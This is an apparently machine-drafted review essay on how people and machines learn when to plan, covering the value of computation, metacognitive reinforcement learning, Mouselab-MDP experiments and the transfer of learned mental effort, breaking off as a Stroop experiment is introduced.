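# Learned policies for when to plan, and how they fail in unfamiliar environments

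## Planning, stored answers and the value of thinking longer

A commuter who has driven to the same office for years takes the usual turns without working out the route, and on nearly every day this serves her well. If she changes jobs and her attention wanders on the first Monday, she may end up outside the old building. Wang and Monterosso (2025) use this example in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* to show how a useful habit becomes a harmful one. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists study how people, animals and machines choose between working out afresh what to do and reusing an answer they already have. These agents learn from experience when working things out is worth the effort, but what they have learned can mislead them once the goal or the surroundings change.

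Planning means working out what to do by simulating the consequences of possible actions before acting. It requires a model, an internal representation of where each action leads. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe planning as a search through a tree. The present situation is the root, each possible action is a branch, and each branch splits again at the next choice. The planner adds up the gains and losses along every path and picks the path with the best total. Because it evaluates outcomes at the moment of choice, a change in its preferences affects its next decision, and so does a change in the environment if the model includes that change.

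The tree of possible plans grows exponentially with depth. A driver with three options at each of ten junctions faces 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes, and an eleventh junction triples the number. This growth makes full search infeasible in all but the smallest environments, according to *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*.

### Kinds of stored answer

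A cache is a stored answer that an agent can use without planning. There are several quite different kinds, and the simplest is a learned action value, a single number for each action in each situation that estimates how much reward tends to follow in the long run. A driver who relies on these values decides to turn left at a junction by comparing two numbers, without simulating either route. Dolan and Dayan describe this as trading computation for memory. Choosing takes little computation, but the agent needs a good deal of direct experience to learn accurate values.

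Experimenters test for a habit by making the reward unappealing. They train a rat to press a lever for sunflower seeds, give it the seeds elsewhere along with an injection that makes it sick, and then return it to the lever. A rat that keeps pressing has a habit, while one that stops was pressing to get the seeds. Rats tend to stop if tested early in training and to keep pressing after long training. Wang and Monterosso report disagreement about whether the brain has by then stored a cached value or only a tendency to repeat what the animal has often done. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found some support for the repetition account in people. The more often participants had made a choice in training, the stronger their habit was at test, and this kind of habit had little relation to the value-based measures.

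A reactive policy is a trained mapping from situation to action that involves no planning, such as a neural network that takes in a chess position and outputs a move. Most of the computation happens in training, and each later use takes only one pass through the network. This is useful in chess because nobody can search the whole game or memorise it. In practice, the strongest engines combine a trained network with planning. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes how programs such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero use a network to judge positions quickly and use those judgements to guide a search of future moves.

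Earlier plans can also serve as caches. A person may simply remember what she decided last week and do it again. This differs from habit because it draws on memory for past events, and amnesic patients, who lack that memory, can still form habits normally. Software agents built on language models do something comparable. The system in *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) extracts plans from finished tasks, stores them as templates, and uses a small, cheap model to fit a template to the next similar task, for instance by putting in a different company and fiscal year. The motive is cost. Planning takes most of the computing in such agents, and much of it repeats earlier work. *AgenticCache* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act in physical settings, where one plan tends to follow another in predictable order. (Engineers also speak of caching when a language model keeps intermediate results for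 text that it has already processed. That avoids repeating an identical calculation, but it stores no answer about what to do.)

An agent can combine planning with stored answers. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a planner that looks ahead where further thought seems most likely to help and uses cached values for the rest of the search tree. Similarly, a driver can plan the first few turns across an unfamiliar town and rely on habit once she reaches the motorway.

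*Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* explains that caching works when the long-run values of actions change slowly enough for old estimates to stay accurate. A stale cache was right for an earlier goal or environment but is wrong for the present one. The commuter with a new job has a new goal, while an American driver who moves to Britain has the same goals but drives on roads where some of the old reactions are dangerous. Neither change updates the stored answer, because a cached value isn't linked to the present worth of the outcome it predicts. In Dolan and Dayan's account, only new experience can correct it.

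Some stored answers are poor from the start. In February 2014 a strike closed part of the London Underground, and about one in 20 of the affected regular commuters kept their new route afterwards, according to an analysis reported by the University of Cambridge. The better route was probably available before the strike, but they had not experimented enough to find it.

### What a thought is worth

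Thinking takes time, so whether to stop and think is therefore a decision too. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the 1960s, when Howard worked out what a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. Matheson and I. J. Good then applied the same reasoning to computation, Good with chess in mind. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory in the late 1980s and early 1990s and gave the standard definition.

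The value of computation is the expected gain from thinking further before acting, minus what the thinking costs. Thinking changes nothing in the world by itself, so the whole gain has to come from choosing a different action. Write Q(a) for the agent's present estimate of what action a is worth, Q′(a) for its estimate after thinking, which it cannot yet know, and c for the cost of thinking in the same units. Then

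VOC = E[max Q′(a)] − max Q(a) − c

where E stands for the average over everything the thinking might reveal. The first term is the expected value of the action chosen after thinking, and the second is the expected value of the action chosen now. If the result is positive, the agent should think. The cost can be energy, time or danger. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. The longer it computes, the better its decision, and the closer the storm.

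Suppose the commuter has two routes. Route A is always worth 10. Route B is worth 14 with probability 0.1 and 5 otherwise. She can find out B's value that day by planning, which here means thinking through the hour, the lights and the likely traffic, but planning takes 1 off her payoff. Without planning, B is worth 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.9 on average, so she takes A and gets 10. With planning, she takes B on the one day in ten when it is worth 14 and A on the others, which averages 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.4 before the deduction. The value of computation is the gain minus the deduction, 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so she should not plan.

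Not planning is still the right decision on the one day in ten when she drives A and B would have been worth 14. With these numbers, planning is worthwhile only if the chance of a good B is between 0.25 and 0.8. Below that range, planning would change her choice too rarely, and above it, she may as well take B without planning.

Chess players seem to follow something like this rule. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in winning chances between the move a chess engine prefers after a minimal look ahead and the move it prefers after a deep search. Across more than 12 million online games, players spent longer on positions where that benefit was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on positions where thinking raised the chance of winning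 by 0.4 than on positions where it had no benefit. The relationship was somewhat stronger in better players. An engine is a rough stand-in for a human mind, and these results don't show that players calculate the benefit of thinking. Russek and colleagues argue only that players behave roughly as if they did.

### Why the exact value is out of reach

An agent deliberates in steps and can stop after any of them, whereas the formula above treats thinking as a single step with a known penalty. Hay and colleagues describe step-by-step deliberation as a metalevel decision problem, in which the agent chooses either which computation to run next or to stop and act. The state is the list of results so far. Each further computation incurs a penalty c, and stopping yields the value of whichever action looks best at that point. A full solution would give the exact value of every possible computation.

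Computing that solution is usually impossible, partly because the value of one step depends on the steps that follow. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, imagines a chess player who ignores a complicated move because she doesn't have time to follow it through. To calculate the value of the first step exactly, an agent has to consider every result that step might give, every step the agent might take next, and so on. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, point out that in planning problems the number of possible states of knowledge grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

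This calculation itself uses up some of the agent's thinking time, which is a more awkward obstacle. Lin proved that the metalevel problem is at most polynomially harder than the underlying planning problem, but solving it still takes appreciably more computation than planning does. The construction in the proof also runs the planner to the end, by which point the agent already has the answer it was deciding whether to look for. Deciding how long to spend on the metalevel problem is another problem of the same kind, one level up, and so on without end. Sezener concludes that perfect control of one's own thinking would often do worse than no control at all, while rough control can beat both.

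The classic approximation values each step of thinking as though it were the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called this assumption untenable in general, yet their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends thinking, the optimal rule does too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Suppose the commuter's planning takes two steps at 0.15 each, and the first step alone settles nothing. Together the steps are worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, but the first alone is worth −0.15, so an agent that looks one step ahead never starts. *Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Gul and colleagues, gives a more realistic case, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate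 before a tornado. One simulation may not provide enough evidence to rule out an evacuation when two or more would. The approximation can therefore make an agent think too little even when its environment has not changed.

### The rule for when to plan, and three errors

Agents need a method that takes less computation than the exact calculation, so they use a metacontrol policy, a rule for deciding whether, when and how much to plan. The rule can be as crude as "think on unfamiliar roads", and people and many machines learn it from how much their past thinking helped. It is also a stored answer, about thinking instead of about roads, so it can go out of date in the same way. A shift is any change of goal, rewards or environment between learning and use. Metacontrol misgeneralization occurs when a metacontrol policy that suited its training chooses too little or too much planning after a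 shift.

Planning too little is more worrying than planning too much. An agent that spends a long time in a stable world, where its stored answers nearly always work, learns that planning is seldom worth the effort. The central question about learned metacontrol is whether such an agent keeps undervaluing planning after the world changes, and so keeps acting on outdated answers even though it could work out the right ones.

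The answer depends on what went wrong, and the commuter could be outside the wrong building for different reasons. Her stored route may be out of date. That alone doesn't mean she made a bad decision about planning. If a road closed overnight and nothing hinted at it, driving the usual way was reasonable even though it ended at a barrier. She makes a wrong decision about whether to plan when she misjudges the value of thinking, given what she could tell at the time. She can do this even when her stored route is good, for instance by comparing routes for ten minutes and then taking the usual one. Or she may have the wrong goal, which more planning would not correct because it would only find a faster route to the wrong place.

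What the agent does after noticing where it is going helps identify the cause. Wang and Monterosso contrast the driver, who corrects her course as soon as she sees her mistake, with a relapsing smoker who realises she is on her way to buy cigarettes and carries on. The driver had a stale cache, whereas the smoker's trouble lies in what she wants at that moment. The two causes can still overlap, because habit may put the cigarette first among the options the smoker considers, and often it is the only one.

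Error counts are less conclusive. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, taught 23 people which of two keys to press for each of six pictures to win a pictured fruit and points. Before each block, they then announced that two of the fruits would now lose points, and gave participants 1.5 seconds per picture to press or hold back. The median participant pressed for a devalued fruit on 5 of 72 trials, and one did so on 47. Nearly all of them could state the rules without error afterwards, and they stood to earn money by following them, so ignorance and wrong goals explain little. But the count alone cannot show whether a slip came from a strong habit or from weak goal-directed control, which is why Watson and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. A slip also doesn't prove a bad decision about planning,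 because some participants may not have had time to plan in 1.5 seconds.

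## How people and machines learn when to plan

An agent that cannot calculate the value of thinking can still learn from the results of its past thinking. In metacognitive reinforcement learning, the agent learns a metacontrol policy by trial and error, based on the rewards its thinking led to and the time and effort it took. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when good results tend to follow it, and metacognitive reinforcement learning does the same for steps of thought. This requires precise definitions of a step of thought and a good result.

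### The metalevel decision problem

Callaway and colleagues give the metalevel decision problem a formal definition with four components:

- The belief state, b, is what the agent currently believes about its options.
- The choices are the available computations and ⊥, which means stopping to act.
- The transition function, T(b, c, b′), gives the probability that computation c will change belief b into belief b′.
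- The reward is −λ for each computation, where λ is the price of one step, and the expected return from the best-looking plan for stopping.

The best metacontrol policy has the highest average total reward, where total reward is the return from acting minus a penalty for all the thinking done beforehand.

One test problem is a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether a share price will rise. A correct forecast earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Each step of thinking produces one piece of evidence for a rise or a fall, so the belief state is a pair of counts. Suppose the forecaster starts at (1, 1), where a guess earns 0 on average, and her first piece of evidence favours a rise. The counts are now (2, 1), so if she forecasts a rise, she will be right with probability 2/3 and earn 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average.

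A second piece of evidence will agree with the first with probability 2/3, taking her to (3, 1), where a guess is worth 1/2. Otherwise she reaches (2, 2), where a guess is worth 0. The average is still 1/3, so the second piece alone doesn't raise the expected value of her guess. But from (2, 2) she could take a third piece, which would raise that value to 1/5. Under this plan, her guess has an expected value of 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.4, and she takes 4/3 more pieces on average. With λ = 0.02, continuing gives her a net gain of 0.067 − 0.027 = 0.04. The one-step rule would stop at (2, 1) and miss this gain.

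Oh and Gobet contrast this with choosing one strategy for each problem, where the choice for one problem has no effect on the next. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives a more general definition, in which the state is the full record of computations and their results. It also allows for limits other than a penalty for each step, such as a fixed budget or a requirement to continue until the answer is certain. Callaway and colleagues' version covers the thinking an agent does before it acts, whereas in *When to Plan* (2026) the agent repeatedly chooses whether to plan throughout a task.

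### Learning what a computation is worth

An agent can learn to predict the value of each computation from a few easily observed features of the situation. The prediction is a weighted sum,

Q(b, c) ≈ w₁f₁(b, c) + w₂f₂(b, c) + …

where each f is a feature and each w is a weight that the agent learns. Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Enhancing metacognitive reinforcement learning using reward structures and feedback*, applied this to a game in which players book a series of flights between six cities. Every flight has a gain or loss shown on the screen, and the computation to choose is how many flights to plan ahead.

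The model has seven features. Four indicate whether the player plans one, two, three or four steps. The other three are whether the plan reaches the end of the game, how many flights it leaves unplanned and how many steps it goes past the end. The starting weights are about −1 for each of the four planning depths, because planning takes effort, +1 for reaching the end, 0 for each unplanned flight and −1 for each extra step. With three flights left, planning one or two steps scores −1, planning three scores −1 + 1 = 0 and planning four scores −1 − 1 = −2. The model therefore almost always plans three steps at first.

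After carrying out the plan, the model adds the money earned to the value it predicts for its new position, subtracts the cost of planning, and compares the result with its original prediction. The cost is λ times the number of possible plans times their length, or 2λ for one step and 24λ for three. The model then revises the weights to fit all its experience so far. If long plans keep earning less than they cost, their weights fall and the model plans less.

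This kind of learning works only if the rewards reveal the benefit of planning. Krueger and colleagues had 304 people play the flight game in one of two versions. In the clear version, planning to the end made a profit, and planning less far ahead made a loss. For the obscure version, they raised or lowered all the amounts in each game, so that in half the games even perfect planning lost at least $10 and in the other half even the most short-sighted player gained at least $10. The change was the same for every route in a game, so planning was worth just as much as in the clear version. Yet players improved significantly only in the clear version. With four flights left, players in the clear version planned an average of 2.96 steps ahead, modestly more than the 2.65 in the obscure version.

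In a second experiment with 324 people, players had to wait after making a short-sighted choice, and the more planning they had skipped, the longer they waited. Players improved during this training, but their advantage after the penalties ended fell just short of statistical significance.

The method of Callaway and colleagues starts from a narrower range of possible values. If thinking more never makes decisions worse on average, the gain from a computation and the best thinking after it must be at least the gain from stopping straight after that computation (VOI₁). It can be no greater than the gain from knowing everything (VPI). A third quantity, VPIsub, is the gain from knowing everything relevant to the particular computation, such as the fate of one city when a simulation concerns only that city. The method learns how to mix them:

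VOC(c, b) ≈ w₁·VOI₁ + w₂·VPI + w₃·VPIsub − w₄·λ

The first three weights add up to 1, and w₄ accounts for the penalty on later steps. For the forecaster at (2, 1), VOI₁ is 0 and VPI is 1/6. An even mixture of the two, minus the penalty for two steps, is 0.083 − 0.04 = 0.043, so she correctly continues.

The method learns quickly because it has few weights. On a problem of choosing which of several options to simulate, its average reward was 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the exact solution and 0.60 for the one-step rule. A standard deep-learning program scored 0.58 after far more training. On planning problems small enough to solve exactly, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the best possible score. However, the method requires an exact model of how its computations change its beliefs, and the work needed to calculate the value of perfect information (VPI) exactly grows exponentially with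 the number of unknowns.

The best weights also depend on the penalty for each step of thinking. In the forecasting problem, Callaway and colleagues looked for the mixture that best matched the exact values. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, that mixture put a weight of 0.76 on VPI and 0.46 on VOI₁, but with a penalty of 0.1 it put all the weight on VOI₁. An agent that learned its weights under the high penalty would therefore look only one step ahead, and would keep doing so after the penalty fell unless it relearned them. In their tornado problem, however, the weights depended little on the number of cities or simulations.

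*DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a system with a learned stopping rule. Its world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, can refine each prediction up to four times. A small component estimates how much another refinement would help, and the system keeps refining while that estimate exceeds a threshold. In training, the component learns from the measured drop in error after each refinement, which requires knowing the true outcome. In use, the true outcome is not available, so the component relies on what it learned in training.

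### Adjusting the planning strategy directly

An agent can also improve its planning without estimating the value of each computation. He and Lieder (2023), in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, describe this as gradient ascent through the space of planning strategies, meaning that the agent repeatedly nudges its strategy in whatever direction raises its return. Their model takes its name, REINFORCE, from the standard algorithm it uses. A strategy is again a set of weights on features, but here the weights determine how likely the agent is to take each planning step:

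π(c | b) is proportional to exp((w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)/τ)

A larger τ makes the choice more random. After each round the agent updates its weights. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, the rule is

w ← w + α · R · Σ ∇ ln π(c | b)

where α is the learning rate and R is the return, the rewards along the chosen route minus the cost of planning. The sum runs over the planning steps taken, and each term points in the direction that makes that step more likely. (The formula that He and Lieder print multiplies each step by its own immediate reward. Read literally, it would credit every gain to the decision to stop and none to the thinking before it, but their description in words is of the whole return, as in the standard algorithm.)

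Suppose a player can take a route past a near location and a far one, or stay put for nothing. Before deciding, she can inspect the near location, inspect the far one or act at once. Her strategy has one weight, on a feature that is 1 for inspecting the far location and 0 for the other choices. With w = 0 and τ = 1, each choice has a probability of 1/3. She pays 1 to inspect the far location, sees a reward of 48 and takes the route, losing 2 at the near location on the way. Her return is 48 − 2 − 1 = 45. The gradient is the value of the feature for the choice she made minus its average over all three choices, 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. With a learning rate of 0.01,

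w ← 0 + 0.01 × 45 × 2/3 = 0.3

The probability that she inspects the far location next time rises from 33% to e^0.3/(e^0.3 + 2), or 40%. If she had found −48 there, she would have stayed put and lost only the fee, and her weight would have fallen by 0.007.

The same arithmetic shows how a strategy can get stuck. If p is the probability of inspecting the far location, w changes by an average of α × p(1 − p) × D per round, where D is how much more the player earns when she inspects it than when she doesn't. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.22 when p is 1/3 and 0.0099 when p is 0.01. So even if far locations become very valuable, a player who has almost stopped inspecting them will at first relearn their value about 22 times more slowly than one who inspects them a third of the time.

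Learning is also slow because the payoff arrives only at the end of the round. He and Lieder consider an internal reward that the mind might generate after each planning step. It equals the value of the route the agent now prefers minus the value of the route it preferred before, both judged by its new beliefs. A player who intends to go left and discovers that the right-hand route is 48 points better gets an internal reward of 48. If she discovers 48 points on the left instead, she gets no internal reward, because she already intended to go left. The internal reward is the gain part of the value of computation, measured after the planning step.

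In some versions of the models, stopping is a separate decision. The player compares the expected total of the best route found so far with a threshold, and becomes more likely to stop as the total rises above it. The threshold can be fixed, fall with each click, or follow the average of the player's past scores. In the last case, the player learns from experience what is good enough, which can make her stop too early when the environment changes. If she is used to scoring 5, she may accept a route worth 6 in a new environment where a little more searching would find 48. In another version, the player calculates after every step what she would earn by acting now, instead of learning the value of stopping from experience.

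Planning can also change without learning about rewards. In the mental habit model, the more often a person has taken a planning step, the more likely she is to take it again, whether or not it helped. Nebe and colleagues found some support for the idea that repetition strengthens actions in this way, and the model applies that idea to thought. A person with such a habit may look busy planning while she examines the same unhelpful part of the problem each time.

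### Making planning visible

These models differ in what they predict about individual steps of thought, which nobody can observe directly. Many planning strategies lead to the same final choice, and people's reports of their own thinking can be wrong. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, describe a task called Mouselab-MDP that gets around this by turning each step of planning into a mouse click. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices.)

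The player guides a spider through a web. From the centre, the spider moves left, up or right, takes another step in the same direction, and then turns left or right to a final location, so there are six possible routes. Each location has a gain or loss, hidden until the player pays a fee to reveal it with a click. She can click as many or as few locations as she likes before moving the spider, and her score is the total along the chosen route minus the fees. Each click stands for thinking about what it would be like to reach that location.

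Jain and colleagues identified 79 strategies that people might use in such tasks, from moving without clicking to searching the final locations for the best prize. They also wrote a program that infers a player's strategy in each round from the clicks. In tests on simulated players, it identified the right strategy in 80% of rounds.

In *Measuring and modelling how people learn how to plan*, He, Jain and Lieder used the task to test whether people learn the strategy that suits their environment. Each of 174 people played 35 rounds in one of three webs, with a fee of 1 per click. In the first web, the largest gains and losses, up to 48 points, were at the final locations, and the locations next to the centre held at most 4. The second web had the opposite pattern, and in the third every location held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points.

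A planning strategy that works very well in one environment can be almost useless in another with the same map and fee. In the web with large rewards at the end, a player who clicks on final locations until she finds the best possible value and then goes there earns about 40 points per round after fees, whereas moving without looking earns 0 on average. In the reversed web, the same strategy earns about 0.3 points because the fees use up nearly all of the gain. Searching the locations next to the centre in the same way would earn about 29.

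In all three webs, players increasingly used strategies that scored well there. Poor strategies became rarer in two of the webs, but not in the one where rewards were equally large everywhere. According to He and colleagues, a good strategy may be easier to discover when the environment has a clear pattern to exploit.

Some people adapted badly, and the fitted REINFORCE model suggested that some of them were reluctant to explore and others hardly learned at all. In the web with large rewards at the end, 11 players were still using poor strategies in the last round, and nine of them had started with a poor strategy and changed it at most once. In the reversed web, the players who ended with poor strategies had fitted learning rates close to zero, but there were only three of them, and the difference from the other players was barely statistically significant. The evidence for reluctance to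 explore is stronger, though it also comes from a small group.

Even practised players sometimes skip planning that would help them. Jain and colleagues analysed data from the web with large final rewards and found that people made no clicks in 10.6% of rounds after a training period, although this was one of the worst strategies available.

### Learning how much to plan

He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, varied the benefit of planning and the fee for it. They assigned 208 people to four conditions, each pairing one of two sets of possible rewards with one of two fees. With small rewards, half of all clicks reveal a gain, which averages 4 points, and after a loss the player can choose another route. The first click is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 points before the fee. With large rewards, a similar calculation gives 160 points, mainly because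 a click can help the player avoid a loss of 1,000 points.

| Possible rewards at each location | Fee per click | Value of the first click before the fee | Average clicks per round | Trend over 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000, −100, −50, 50, 100 | 5 | 160 | 5.58 | rising |
| −1,000, −100, −50, 50, 100 | 1 | 160 | 5.69 | rising |
| −6, −4, −2, 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | falling |
| −6, −4, −2, 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.59 | falling |

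People planned more when planning was more worthwhile. The fee had little effect on how much they planned when a click was worth 160 points but a large effect when it was worth 2, as the value of computation implies. The averages leave out 15 people who never clicked. Never clicking was the right policy when rewards were small and the fee was high, but it was a mistake that lost many points when rewards were large, so the results may omit some of the people who most undervalued planning.

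This experiment also suggested that people can adapt badly because they learn too fast. With small rewards and a low fee, players whose planning moved in the wrong direction had an average fitted learning rate of 0.025, compared with 0.006 for those who adapted best. He and colleagues think the fast learners overreacted to each round and swung between too much planning and too little.

### Which learning rule fits people best

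In their 2023 paper, He and Lieder combined the learning rules with the additions to make 86 models and fitted them to the clicks of all 382 people in the two experiments. They then estimated what share of people each family of models described best.

| Family of models | All 382 people | The 224 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient learning (REINFORCE) | 41% | 47% |
| No learning | 34% | 25% |
| Learned value of computation | 20% | 21% |
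| Mental habit | 6% | 7% |

Gradient learning best described more people than any other model, but still fewer than half, and a model with no learning came second. Even among the 224 learners, whom He and Lieder had selected because their planning had changed, the model with no learning best described a quarter. This may be partly because one change of strategy was enough to count as a learner in the first experiment, and a single change can happen by chance.

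The best model also depended on what people had to learn. With the no-learning model left out, gradient learning best described 72% of learners in the experiment on types of strategy. In the experiment on amounts of planning, it best described 50%, and learning the value of computation best described 40%. There was substantial evidence for internal rewards in 104 learners and substantial evidence against them in another 104. Most people's clicks did not support a separate threshold for stopping.

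He and Lieder's results conflict in part with the earlier finding that people adapted to all three webs. For the web with equally large rewards everywhere, He and Lieder classified strategies by the first click alone and found that suitable strategies became rarer over time. He, Jain and Lieder had ranked strategies by their simulated scores and found the opposite in the same experiment. He and Lieder acknowledge that their classification may be at fault, but the conflict is unresolved, so it is uncertain whether people adapt to that web.

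He and Lieder also found that when planning had little benefit, people planned less than the best strategy would, which is close to undervaluing planning. The fitted models reduced their clicks to nearly the best level, but people went further. He and Lieder infer that planning burdens people in some way that the models leave out. Felso argues similarly in a dissertation that planning which looks insufficient can be optimal once we count the burden on the individual, such as the effort of looking far ahead. On this view, the players were right to stop early. To show that someone undervalues planning, a researcher therefore needs to know how much effort it takes her as well as what it would earn.

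### Discovering an unfamiliar strategy

In all these experiments, people may have been choosing between strategies they already knew. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, He and Lieder designed a web whose best strategy was so unusual that nobody was likely to know it in advance. Exactly one branch began with a gain, and its two final locations held +50 and −50. Inspecting a location cost 1 next to the centre, 3 in the middle and 30 at the end. The best strategy was to find the branch that began with a gain, pay 30 to inspect one of its final locations and then go to whichever held +50. Paying 30 is worthwhile because guessing between the two locations earns 0 on average and knowing earns 50, but it seems too expensive to anyone who has not noticed that inspecting one location reveals the value of the other.

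The 349 people in the analysis each played 120 rounds. The share using the best strategy rose from 0.8% in the first round to 28.6% in the last. People can therefore discover a new way of planning from experience alone, but most were not using the best strategy in the last round.

Among the models that learn, gradient learning described 61% of people best and mental habit 39%. Fewer than 1% were best described by a model that learns which of 79 ready-made strategies earns the most. The large share for habit is misleading, because 21 of the 121 people whom the habit model fitted best had inspected every location early on, worked out how the web was built and then switched to the best strategy. They paid heavily for those first clicks and earned the money back later. Their behaviour hardly changed after the switch, so the fitting procedure classed it as habit. None of the models can represent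 such sudden insight, and when fitted to people's clicks, they all discovered the best strategy more slowly than people did.

This also makes it hard to say which kind of learner does better. He (2025), a dissertation on this line of research, concludes that people who fit the reinforcement-learning models outperformed those who fit the habit model. But in the discovery experiment, people who fit the habit model scored higher than those who fit the leading gradient model, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who fit a simpler version of it.

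He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, studied why some people are better than others at discovering planning strategies. They added three mechanisms to the gradient model and fitted it again to the same players. A version with internal rewards for useful information best described about 30% of players, and a version in which each player finds mental effort unpleasant or enjoyable best described 35%, with some players in both groups. Both groups scored higher than the rest and made more clicks, 1.87 per round compared with about 1.2.

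The 9% who seemed to work out after each step what they would earn by stopping scored worse, at −7.8 per round against −2.5. They made only 0.43 clicks per round on average, so in many rounds they did not plan at all. This calculation may encourage people to stop early because it leaves out what they could still discover. These are correlations between fitted models and scores, so they don't prove that the mechanisms caused the difference. Even with the additions, the models did not discover the strategy as quickly as people did.

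### Clicking as a stand-in for thought

Each click has a stated price and always reveals the correct answer, whereas the effort of thinking is hard to quantify and a person can imagine a journey wrongly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that paying for information may change how people plan. When other researchers compared an older click-based task with eye tracking, people who had to click gathered less information, and in a somewhat different order. The amount of clicking is therefore a poor measure of how much people would plan in their heads. Comparing the amount of clicking between conditions is safer, provided that making planning more useful would have the same effect without the clicks. Jain and colleagues also point out that the clicking task may be the more realistic one when outcomes are hard to imagine and people cannot look them up.

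Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024), in *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking*, think that having to click probably leads people to use different strategies from those they use in ordinary life. They tracked players' eyes instead, and showed the points at a location only while the player looked at it. The 28 players had 15 seconds to choose a route through 11 locations. Before the first move, they looked at each location one step away 1.55 times on average, but at each of the most distant ones only 0.26 times. They tended to look along one path or switch to a neighbouring alternative, and the further along a path they had looked, the less likely they were to continue. Like clicks, glances are an indirect measure of planning, since people can look without planning and plan with their eyes shut. The routes and points changed in every round and the analysis did not track learning,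 so the experiment shows how people plan under time pressure but not how they learned to do so.

He's dissertation reports that the main findings held in a more naturalistic planning task, which is some evidence that they do not depend on the clicks. But in the experiments on types of strategy, amounts of planning and discovery, each person stayed in one kind of environment throughout. These experiments show people learning to plan in ways that suit their environment, but they do not test what those people would do if its rewards or costs later changed.

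## How learned effort carries over to new situations

People can't learn the value of mental effort separately for every situation, so they apply what they learned in one to others that resemble it. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, give the example of a student driver who learns to watch the speedometer and the car in front. In a different car, the familiar steering wheel and pedals help her do the same. But she may also have learned to look at her phone whenever it makes a sound, and doing so while driving could cause a crash. Carrying a learned value of mental effort over to a situation where it is wrong is called maltransfer.

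Most of the evidence concerns cognitive control, the effort of directing attention and overriding automatic responses. Deciding how much control to exert resembles deciding how much to plan, because both involve weighing effort against reward. However, a person can concentrate hard without simulating any consequences, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about planning.

### Adding up the features

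Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, proposed the Learned Value of Control model to explain how such learning happens. Like Krueger and colleagues' model of the flight game, it predicts value from a weighted sum of features, but here the features describe the situation instead of the plan. The version that Bustamante and colleagues tested is

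LVOC(s, c) = w₁f₁(s, c) + w₂f₂(s, c) + … − cost(s, c)

where s is the situation and c is the amount of control, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. Each feature f stands for something that may be present, such as blue ink. It equals c if that thing is present and 0 if it is not. One further feature equals c in every situation, and its weight is the learned value of effort in general. The cost includes the time taken, the effort itself and a charge for changing the level of control since the last attempt.

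After each attempt, the model revises its weights using the reward minus a penalty for the control it used. It keeps a range of plausible values for each weight. To choose a level of control, it draws one value at random from each range and picks the level with the highest predicted reward after the penalty, so it experiments more when the ranges are wide. Each weight belongs to a feature, so it applies immediately to any new situation with that feature. If effort has been worthwhile whenever blue ink appeared, the model predicts that it will also be worthwhile for a new word in blue ink.

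Adding up a learned weight for each feature gives the wrong value for effort when two features together have the opposite effect from each alone. In the Stroop task, people see colour words that are often in ink of another colour, such as the word RED in blue ink. Reading the word is automatic, while naming the ink colour takes effort. Suppose naming the colour earns 10 points more than reading when either blue ink or the word RED appears without the other, and the effort subtracts 1 point. A weight of 10 on each feature gives the right value when only one is present, 10 − 1 = 9. For RED in blue ink, the same weights give 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. If reading earns 10 points more for that combination, the true value of naming the colour is −10 − 1 = −11.

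If reading also earns 10 points more when neither feature is present, no other weights will work either. In any weighted sum of the two features, the prediction for both plus the prediction for neither must equal the sum of the predictions for each feature alone. But the true values, before subtracting the penalty for effort, add up to −20 on one side of this equation and +20 on the other.

Adding a separate feature for the combination solves the problem. With a general weight of −10, weights of 20 on blue ink and on RED, and a weight of −40 on the two together, the model gets all four cases right. Bustamante and colleagues describe this kind of rule as unlearnable for their model, yet the features they list for it include combinations. With those features, the model could learn the exception from experience, but at first it would judge a new combination mostly by adding the weights of its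 separate features.

### Too much effort in the Stroop task

Bustamante and colleagues designed an experiment to exploit this weakness. On each trial, participants saw a colour word in mismatched ink and pressed a key for either the ink colour or the word. Only one of the two answers earned points, and participants had to learn which from experience.

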